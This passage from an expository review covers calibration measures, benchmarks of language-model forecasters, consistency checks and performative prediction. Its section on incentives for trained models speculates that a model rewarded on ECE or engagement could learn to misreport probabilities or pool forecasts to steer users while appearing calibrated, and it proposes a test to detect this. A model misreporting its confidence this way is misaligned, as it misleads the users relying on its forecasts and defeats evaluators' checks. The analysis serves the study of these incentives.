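To cover measures that depend on the order of the rounds, Gokul and colleagues compare two ways of generating a record. In the calibrated version, every forecast is 1/2 and every event is a fair coin toss. In the miscalibrated version, the events are still fair coin tosses, but each 0 comes with a forecast of 1/2 and each 1 with a forecast of 1. A complete and sound measure gives the miscalibrated version a higher expected penalty once the record is long enough.

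If the rounds are changed from calibrated to miscalibrated one at a time, the expected penalty must rise at some step. The only difference at that step is whether the forecast for an event that occurs is 1/2 or 1, so there must be some history after which forecasting 1/2 for an event that is certain to occur gives a lower expected penalty than forecasting 1. Gokul and colleagues build a sequence of independent events in which this history has a positive probability, so a forecaster who lies only after this history lowers the expected penalty.

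Gokul and colleagues also show a limit on measures that are truthful for every possible process, including those with related events. When events are independent and occur 75% of the time, the expected penalty for honestly saying 0.75 must be at least a third of the expected penalty for saying 0.5. The penalty for honesty therefore cannot become negligible while the penalty for the false report stays large. The Brier score meets this condition, with expected penalties of 0.1875 for saying 0.75 and 0.25 for saying 0.5, but only because it penalizes honest forecasters heavily. Gokul and colleagues note that Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in 2026.

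### Measures that are almost truthful

The gain from lying can be extremely small, because it may depend on a very unlikely history. Gokul and colleagues show how to achieve this by adjusting an existing measure. Using the smooth calibration error per forecast, smCE, and the Brier score, BS, the adjusted penalty is

$$\max\{\mathrm{smCE}-T^{-\alpha},\,0\}+T^{-\alpha}\,\mathrm{BS},$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1/2 that the evaluator chooses.

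Subtracting the threshold $T^{-\alpha}$ cancels the errors that an honest forecaster is likely to make by chance. The honest forecaster's calibration penalty is then almost always zero, and misreporting cannot lower it further. The small Brier term discourages misreporting because false reports increase the expected squared error. It also keeps the total penalty for uncertain events above zero, so any gain from misreporting is small relative to that penalty. Both adjustments shrink as $T$ grows, so the measure remains complete and sound.

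With α = 1/4, the threshold for 300 rounds is about 0.24. In the three-block example, the honest forecaster's smooth calibration error cannot exceed 50/300, or about 0.17, which is below the threshold, so only the Brier term counts. Cancelling the coin tosses now raises the expected penalty, from 0.0200 for the honest forecaster to 0.0216 for the strategic one.

Gokul and colleagues prove that for long enough records, no strategy can reduce the expected penalty by more than

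$$\tfrac14\exp\!\left(-T^{1-2\alpha}/32\right).$$

With α = 1/4, the largest possible gain is about 0.011 for 10,000 forecasts and less than $10^{-14}$ for a million, if the formula already applies at these lengths. They also prove that no complete and sound measure can make the largest possible gain shrink at an exponential rate, even one as slow as $0.999^T$, so there is little room for improvement in theory.

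This near-truthfulness comes with lower sensitivity to miscalibration. With a threshold of 0.24, a forecaster could report 0.7 for 300 events that occur half the time and incur no calibration penalty, although the Brier term would still rise slightly. At 10,000 forecasts, the threshold is 0.10. An evaluator can lower the threshold by choosing a larger α, but this weakens the guarantee against misreporting.

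### Truthfulness and the users of forecasts

The conflict with honesty is stronger for a measure that protects every user who trusts the forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) call a measure *decision-theoretic* if it is always at least a fixed fraction of the U-calibration error, which bounds the external regret of every such user. They prove that a complete decision-theoretic measure can give an honest forecaster a penalty of order $T$ when a dishonest one could keep it to order $\sqrt T$.

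The conflict arises because a tiny change in a forecast can change what a user does. Suppose the rates of a sequence of events all lie within a millionth of 1/2. Whenever an event occurs, all later rates are slightly higher than its rate, and whenever one does not occur, all later rates are slightly lower. By the end, some number c lies above the rate of every event that occurred and below the rate of every event that did not.

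A user who can buy tickets at price c and trusts honest forecasts will buy only tickets for events that do not occur. Over 1,000 rounds, this user loses about 250, while a user who bought every ticket would roughly break even. A decision-theoretic measure must therefore penalize the honest forecaster heavily. But the events are almost indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, so a complete measure gives only a small penalty to a forecaster who always says exactly 1/2.

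This sequence requires event rates of extraordinary precision. Qiao and Zhao show that the conflict largely disappears if each rate includes some random noise. They propose the *step calibration error*,

$$\max_c\left|\sum_{t:\,p_t\le c}(y_t-p_t)\right|,$$

which is within a factor of two of the total cutoff calibration error. They then average it over random subsets of rounds, as in the SSCE. With noise of size s, an honest forecaster's penalty is at most about $\sqrt{\log(1/s)}$ times the lowest possible one, plus a term that grows only as a power of $\log(T/s)$. For independent events, the penalty is within a constant factor of the lowest possible even without noise.

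Subsampling alone does not fix U-calibration in the same way, even with noise, because U-calibration also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. It does not penalize a forecaster for giving 0.25 to impossible events and 0.75 to an equal number of certain ones, but the step calibration error does.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

A forecaster may care about both its score and what its users do. For example, a financial analyst who earns a commission on every purchase wants investors to buy more often. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) ask how much such a forecaster can gain if users trust its forecasts only while it passes a calibration test.

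Suppose an asset rises with probability 0.8 on half of all days and 0.2 on the other half, and the analyst knows which days are which. An investor can pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the asset rises, and does so whenever the analyst's forecast is at least 0.6. If the analyst reports honestly, the investor buys on half of the days and gains an average of 0.2 per ticket.

The analyst can instead say 0.6 on all the good days and on a randomly chosen half of the bad days. The asset rises on 60% of those days, because two-thirds of them have a rate of 0.8 and one-third a rate of 0.2. On the remaining bad days, the analyst honestly says 0.2. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the investor now buys on 75% of days and gains nothing on average, while the analyst collects 50% more in commissions.

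Jain and Perchet prove that a calibration test allows exactly this kind of merging. They assume that the process behind the events is stable over time, and that the penalty for failing the test outweighs any gain from occasional failures. In the long run, the forecaster can then pool events with different rates in any way, report each pool's average rate, and remain calibrated, but it cannot make its forecasts more extreme than the event rates. Its payoff is the same as in *Bayesian persuasion*, a model from economic theory, except that the calibration test replaces the sender's advance commitment to a rule for revealing information.

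The merged forecasts can be very misleading on individual days. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, a financial platform gains reputation from precise forecasts but keeps users on the site longer with vague ones. Each day, the market has either a 5% or a 95% chance of being in a good state. For suitable weights on the two goals, the platform's best strategy is to say 15% or 85%. To remain calibrated, it says 85% on one in nine of the days when the true chance is 5%.

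When an honest forecaster is available for comparison, the Brier score shows that merging makes the forecasts worse. In the example with the analyst, the expected Brier score is 0.16 for honest forecasts and 0.22 for merged ones. Regret doesn't reveal the merging, because buying and refusing have the same average payoff on days when the forecast is 0.6.

Investors could ignore the stated probabilities and learn from experience which action works best after each forecast. Jain and Perchet show that, against many standard learning methods, the forecaster can gain at least as much as under the calibration test. In one example, the forecaster uses two forecasts consistently for half of the game and then swaps their meanings. The investors' choices depend on the old record for some time after the swap, and the forecaster's average payoff is about 2.55, compared with at most 2 under the calibration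 test.

### Incentives for trained models

These results are theorems about forecasters who know the event rates, and they do not show that any language model misreports. Whether a trained model would misreport depends on how developers reward it and what information it has access to. The following points are inferences from the theory.

Training a model with the Brier score on each answer separately does not reward misreporting, but training it to achieve a low ECE over many answers does. The model could learn to misreport without any understanding of ECE, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Pooling forecasts near the average is probably easier to learn than adjusting forecasts to cancel earlier chance errors, because pooling requires no information about earlier outcomes.

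Developers could also favour uninformative forecasts simply by choosing the model version with the lower ECE. Suppose they test two versions on 1,000 independent questions whose event rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first version reports the true rate for every question and has an expected ten-bin ECE of about 0.03. The second always forecasts 0.5 and has an expected ECE of about 0.010, so developers would usually choose it. Checking the Brier score as well would prevent this mistake, because the expected score is 0.167 for the first version and 0.25 for the second, and lower is better.

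A model can cancel past errors only if it can see its own record, for example in its prompt, and has an incentive to improve its calibration score. The possible gain is also small. In the three-block example it is only 0.013 in ECE, which might be too small to influence training given the other variation in the score.

A model can gain by merging forecasts if a developer rewards it for keeping users engaged or getting them to buy something, and checks only that its probabilities are calibrated. This resembles the situation of Jain and Perchet's platform, except that the model would have to discover the strategy through training.

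An evaluator could test for cancellation directly by asking a model the same questions with different records in its prompt. The records should contain unrelated events, so that they give no information about the new questions. If the model gives nearly certain events a probability close to 1/2 only when doing so would balance the record, it is probably responding to the score.

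## Language models scored on real events and on consistency

Researchers test language models' forecasts by comparing them with real events, or by checking whether a model's answers to related questions obey the rules of probability, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. By December 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as leading human forecasters on several tests. There is less evidence about their calibration, and some of the worst published scores probably result from a misunderstanding about what the models' numbers meant.

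### Why the questions should still be open

The most reliable test is to ask the model about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. This can take months or years, so many researchers use *backtesting* instead. They ask about events whose outcomes they already know and try to keep later information from the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which the answers can leak to the model and inflate its score.

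Testing a model only on questions that have already resolved can reveal some of the answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows the question had resolved by 2025 can deduce that the answer is No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a Yes yet. In one published benchmark, a model that knew the questions had already resolved could answer at least 3.8% of them without forecasting. In another, the figure was at least 10%.

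Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different flaw, because the news covers what happened far more than what didn't. One dataset of such questions included whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask in advance. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset correctly.

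Search engines leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to dates before the October announcement, but one result still mentioned the prize. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found that one forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% otherwise. Not all of this difference is leakage, since an article published before the event can name the eventual winner as one of the candidates.

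The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They concede that this could have been a guess, because in October the press was already discussing a meeting. The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, as long as the developer does not change the model or its standing instructions afterwards.

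*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It gives the models no search results and examines how their scores vary with the timing of events relative to their training cutoffs. If a model's error rose sharply at the cutoff, it would suggest that the model had memorized some of the earlier outcomes.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe its design as of October 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks, forecasters receive 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are generated by applying templates to public data (for example, whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average). The rest come from prediction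 markets and forecasting sites. The institute updates the results every night as questions resolve, and waits 50 days before it ranks a new system.

The score is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Forecasters answer different questions, so the questions' unpredictability no longer cancels out when comparing scores. For market questions, the institute estimates difficulty from the market's own Brier score. For the others, it fits a statistical model that separates the effect of each question from the effect of each forecaster. The adjusted score penalizes a poor forecast less on a hard question than on an easy one.

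The human benchmark comes from *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered questions in July 2024. Their adjusted score was 0.081. The best language model in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The superforecasters and GPT-4.5 answered no questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on other models that linked the two periods.

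GPT-4.5's score also came partly from copying market prices. On one of the two leaderboards, models receive the current market price in the prompt. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Human forecasters can look at market prices too, but Paleka and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should measure how much a forecaster improves on those prices.

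In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models that search for information and combine their forecasts. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. The one-sided p-value for its overall comparison with the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the tested direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

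A high p-value does not prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the institute describes parity only as likely. It warns that its superforecaster data dates from 2024 and that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, and firms that sell AI forecasts have a commercial interest in the result.

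Ranking forecasters on a leaderboard can also reward gambling. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of 100 questions will resolve Yes with probability 0.9 if party A wins and 0.1 if party B wins. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 every time and has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who answers 0.9 every time scores about 0.09 if party A wins and 0.73 if it loses. The gambler's expected score of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If many systems enter and gamble in different directions, one of them will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models gamble this way.

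ForecastBench measures accuracy, so AI systems can match superforecasters on it without being equally well calibrated. An ordinary Brier score of 0.10 is compatible with any ECE from 0 to about 0.32, because a forecaster can make up for poor calibration by separating likely events from unlikely ones.

Calibration alone would not show which forecaster is better either, since the less informative one can have the lower ECE. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals and one question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance has an ECE of 0. One who gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest has an ECE of about 0.01 but a better Brier score.

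### Professionals and markets

Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same open questions, which avoids the need to extrapolate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on December 1, 2026 that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from significant (p = 0.935). The scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points, which on yes-or-no questions means they typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals. By spring 2026, the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points.

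In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Combining more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that AI systems have also placed highly in open tournaments, holding five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. The article, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls recent tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons.

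*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compares forecasts by AI agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Polymarket prices on 54 questions. With access to search, six models came within about three points of the market on the benchmark's accuracy index, some above it and some below. Without search, every model did worse than the market. On the full set of questions, the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant forecast.

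*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions with similar accuracy, and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. With so few matches, chance alone can produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.10, so small differences in ECE would be weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

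### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, one of the few tests devoted to calibration, which Nel built from contracts on the prediction market Kalshi. In December 2025, Nel tested five recent models on 300 questions that had closed in October and November, 40% of which resolved Yes. The ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident.

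Chance explains only a small part of these scores. The table shows the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have with the same number of forecasts in each bin. The last three columns help explain why the scores differ so much.

| Model | ECE | ECE from chance alone | Times it answered "yes" | Times its number was 50 or more | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
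| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.06 | 109 | 123 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 0.05 | 96 | 257 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 0.05 | 72 | 180 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 0.05 | 81 | 222 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 0.04 | 69 | 299 | 14.8 points |

The prompt asked each model to answer yes or no and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was almost certainly giving its confidence in its own answer. The calculation treated a "no" with a confidence of 95 as a 95% chance of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" counted as a large error.

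Three of the other models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Each answered "no" but gave a number of at least 50 on more than 100 questions. Judging by the totals, Claude Opus 4.5 did this much less often, which may be the main reason for its better ECE.

The last column avoids most of this confusion by comparing each model's confidence in its own answer with how often it was right. GPT-5.2 was 80.1% confident on average and right 65.3% of the time. This still shows overconfidence, but by about 15 points instead of 40. The standard error is a little under 3 points if the questions are independent. The evidence of overconfidence is therefore strong for four of the models and weak for Claude Opus 4.5.

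Nel also concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 produced the longest reasoning and had the highest ECE. The mix-up over the numbers removes most of the support for this conclusion. The test also compared different models, so it could not isolate the effect of reasoning.

KalshiBench is also a backtest. The questions closed after the models' stated cutoffs but before Nel asked the models, and two of the models had a cutoff in October 2025, the month the first questions closed. Even so, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%, and only slightly (0.227 compared with 0.240). The mix-up would have worsened the other models' Brier scores too.

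### Training for better calibration

More recent work suggests training can improve calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on about 2,100 questions to search for evidence and make forecasts. The model's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any commercial model in the comparison, which included Claude Opus 4.5. Its ECE also fell from 0.099 to 0.065 when it could see the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it had neither search nor the price.

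A consistent improvement across these settings is more convincing than any single figure. But the untrained model submitted forecasts for only 79% of the questions in the main test, while the trained one answered nearly all, so the two scores may cover different questions. Chance could also account for most of the remaining 0.128 if the test used 100 forecasts, but for little of it if the test used 1,000.

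### Reading confidence from inside the model

Sarfati and colleagues asked whether a language model's internal state gives a better probability than the one it reports. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token it processes. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the activations from one layer to estimate the probability that the model's answer will turn out to be right. Training the probe does not change the model.

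The main model studied was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which was trained for forecasting. It answered each of 302 open-ended questions ten times, and another language model judged whether its answers were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. When Eternis-Forecaster stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

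The 3,020 answers are not independent, because each question appears ten times. If they were independent, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.02 with evenly spread forecasts. If the ten answers to each question were always right or wrong together, chance would give an ECE of about 0.06. The stated confidence has a larger error than chance would explain in either case, while the probe's error could be mostly noise.

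The gap was larger for two general-purpose models, each tested on 2,960 answers. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE was 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for the probe. For GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 0.255 and 0.102. Chance would again account for roughly 0.02 to 0.06.

These comparisons favor the probe, because it learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence was not corrected using the same data. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, both distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well, and each gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time. A simple correction of the stated confidence, as in calibeating, might therefore have closed most of the gap. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected stated confidence had a lower ECE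 than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143).

For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. Correcting the stated numbers would not achieve this, so the model's activations seem to contain information missing from its stated confidence. The researchers work at Goodfire and at Eternis, the company that developed the main forecasting model.

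In the same paper, the researchers forced a larger version of the Eternis model to answer without reasoning, and its stated confidence hardly changed. Its accuracy on the main test set was only 1.9 percentage points higher with reasoning.

### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

All of these tests need outcomes, and the outcome of a question about 2035 will not be known for years. But some errors can be detected immediately. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a probability of 0.5 that it will not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1.

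A trader could profit from this mistake by selling two tickets, one that pays 1 if the event happens and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. A forecaster who acted on the model's probabilities would pay 0.60 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The trader would collect 1.10 and pay out 1 on the winning ticket, making a profit of 0.10 whether or not the event happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is a *Dutch book*. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader would buy both tickets instead.

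Forecasts are *coherent* if they fit some probability distribution. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of forecasts is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets at the forecast probabilities that guarantees a profit. The size of the guaranteed profit can therefore measure incoherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces this idea to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and 2003.

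Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, apply it to language models. Let $p_i$ be the forecast for event i and $b_i$ the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event i happens in scenario j and 0 otherwise. Their measure, the *arbitrage profit*, is

$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The trader chooses the bets that earn the most in the worst scenario, with total stakes of at most 1. In the example, the profit of 0.10 comes from two tickets, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05. This number also measures how far the forecasts are from coherent. Changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 moves each by 0.05, and no coherent pair has a smaller maximum change.

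A Dutch book can show that a model is miscalibrated before any outcomes are known. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to every event in a list and 0.5 to every negation, and a share f of the events happen. The gaps between forecast and frequency are $|f-0.6|$ and $|(1-f)-0.5|$, which add up to at least 0.1 for any f. The ECE over both sets of questions is the average of the two gaps, so it is at least 0.05. This lower bound can fail when forecasts vary, because errors in opposite directions can cancel among events with the same forecast.

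### Consistency checks on language models

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed simple consistency checks, such as negation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* extended the work to ten rules. For example, a model should give two wordings of the same question the same probability. If A implies B, the model must give B at least as high a probability as A. The probability it gives A, multiplied by the probability it gives B given A, must equal the probability it gives both.

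The paper measures incoherence by a trader's guaranteed profit in a market whose prices change as the trader bets. For an event with forecast p and a negation with forecast r, the profit is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,r}\right).$$

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1 instead of 1 and score about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because this measure penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

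The researchers tested eight models from 2024, most of them on 5,000 sets of related questions, and compared each model's consistency with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and for some checks on conditional probabilities the correlation was above 0.9. The researchers also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove opportunities for arbitrage. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it targeted but not on the others, and it did not make them more accurate.

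These checks are promising for conditional forecasts, because a question about what will happen if a party wins cannot be scored against real events if the party loses. Models may be weaker at such forecasts, though. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that models had done significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier.

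Andrews and Sarkar ran a larger test, with 15 models and 365,100 forecast requests. They gave each model a stock's daily returns for the previous 60 days and divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges form 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain event. One example is the return falling in either of the middle two ranges. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, as different users might, and repeated this for 100 stock-date pairs.

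In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the middle two ranges but 0.8167 to their combination. The separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, so a trader could buy the two separate tickets, sell the combined one and make a guaranteed profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

This model was the most coherent of the 15, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. As in the 2024 tests, more coherent models tended to be more accurate, and the rank correlation was 0.91.

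GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers gave it all 14 questions at once. It rose when they added a news headline about the company or a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Some irrelevant remarks increased it about tenfold. Averaging repeated answers reduced incoherence only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions. The model's incoherence therefore comes mostly from stable differences in how it treats related questions.

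### Coherence without knowledge

A forecaster can pass a consistency check without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. One that assigns 0.5 to every question and its negation always passes the negation check, because the two probabilities add up to 1, but its forecasts cannot help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones.

A richer set of questions would show that this forecaster is inconsistent. In the stock test, it would give 0.5 to each of the four ranges, although only one can occur. A trader could sell it a bet on each range for a total of 2 and pay out only 1, an arbitrage profit of 0.25 per unit staked. All 15 models did better than this.

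But a forecaster can pass every check in the same test by giving each range a probability of 1/4 and adding these up for the combinations. This method doesn't use the stock's history, and its arbitrage profit is zero. Its Brier score over the 14 events is 0.2143 whichever range occurs, so it would also have been slightly more accurate than the worst of the 15 models.

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also perfectly coherent. They suggest using the arbitrage profit as a training reward for language models. Developers who did this would also need to reward accuracy, because a model could earn the full reward for coherence by giving every range the same probability.

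## Forecasts that change the events they predict

A forecast is *performative* if publishing it changes the probability of the event it concerns. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, and a forecast of light traffic can fill a road with cars. A forecast of rain is not performative, because it doesn't affect the weather.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the 1954 replies by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon, who wrote about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect, from public ones, which may affect what people do. All three showed that a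 public prediction can come true even if people react to it.

Let $f(p)$ be the probability of the event after the forecaster publishes $p$. A forecast of 0 cannot lead to a probability below 0, and a forecast of 1 cannot lead to one above 1. If $f$ is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal, where $f(p)=p$, somewhere between 0 and 1. A forecast at that point, called a *fixed point*, is correct once everyone has reacted to it.

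The argument proves that a correct forecast exists but gives no practical way to find one. Economists took up the idea, but machine learning researchers largely ignored it until 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues proposed a general framework for models that change their own data. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the term *outcome performativity* for the situation relevant here, where the outcome depends on both the facts of the case and the prediction.

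### Reacting to the current forecast

Foster and Vohra's guarantee depends on outcomes not reacting to the random draw of the current forecast, but they can react once the forecast is published. If an event occurs exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, as in Oakes's counterexample, the ECE is at least 1/2 however the forecaster randomizes.

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call forecasts *leaky* if others see them before the outcome is settled. They show that smooth calibration, which lets errors at neighbouring forecasts cancel, is achievable even when forecasts are leaky. Against the opponent just described, a forecaster can alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%. The event then occurs every other time, and all the forecasts are close to 50%. More generally, a forecaster can keep the smooth calibration error small against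 any opponent. The method uses no randomness, so seeing the forecast early gives the opponent no advantage. In their work on forecast hedging, Foster and Hart proved the same result for a related property, continuous calibration.

When an event's probability responds to the forecast in a fixed and continuous way, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must make most of its forecasts near fixed points, where the forecast equals the probability it produces. The method therefore finds the forecasts that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had proved exist. Their usefulness depends on how the event responds.

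### Drift towards the forecast

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a self-fulfilling forecast as a weighted average. If q is the event's probability without any forecast, then

$$f(p)=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)q,$$

where α is the strength of the influence. Inflation may work like this, because people who expect prices to rise buy early and push them up.

Suppose α is 0.8 and q is 0.3. A forecast of 0.9 raises the event's probability to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The forecast is 0.6 above the probability the event would have had without it, but only 0.12 above the new probability. Recorded outcomes reflect only the smaller gap, which in general is $(1-\alpha)(p-q)$, here a fifth of the original error.

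The only calibrated forecast is still 0.3, so a long enough record will reveal the mistake, but this takes more data. For forecasts of 0.9, a gap of 0.12 equals two standard errors after 25 events, while a gap of 0.6 equals two standard errors after one. An evaluator who tolerates gaps of up to 0.05 would accept any forecast from 0.05 to 0.55.

Sequential betting tests remain valid when forecasts influence events, because the probability they test already includes that influence. But they don't test whether a forecast matches the probability the event would have had without the forecast. An evaluator who bets at the true rate of 0.78 against forecasts of 0.9 needs about 48 outcomes for the e-value to reach 20, if it grows at its average rate. If the forecasts had no influence and the true rate were 0.3, an evaluator betting at 0.3 would need about three.

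### Two self-fulfilling forecasts

Suppose instead that a bank run has probability 0.1 after any forecast below 1/2 and 0.9 after any forecast of 1/2 or more. A newspaper that always publishes a forecast of 0.1 is calibrated, and so is one that always publishes 0.9. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, and no bet against either has an expected profit. Yet among 100 such banks, about 10 would have runs if the first newspaper made the forecasts, and about 90 if the second did.

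Neither newspaper's record shows what would have happened after the other's forecast. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain the difficulty using two terms from the 2020 framework. A predictor is *performatively stable* if no alternative does better on the data that the predictor produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no alternative would do better on the data that the alternative would have produced. An evaluator can check stability from one predictor's record, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other predictor would have produced.

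Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a smoother version of the bank run, with

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the frequency of runs that followed it, the first forecast determines where later ones end up. A first forecast of 0.5 leads to a frequency of 0.476, and later forecasts fall towards 0.1. A first forecast of 0.65 leads to a frequency of 0.660, and later forecasts rise towards 0.9. Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced can therefore make it calibrated without making its starting assumption any more reasonable.

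Only an intervention can show whether a forecast changes the event it predicts, an effect called outcome performativity. An evaluator could publish different forecasts, or none, for randomly chosen cases and compare how often the event occurs. *Actions Have Consequences* proposes intervention testing to detect this effect. An experiment with traffic forecasts would delay some drivers by a few minutes, but one with forecasts of bank runs could cause a run.

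### A warning that prevents what it warns of

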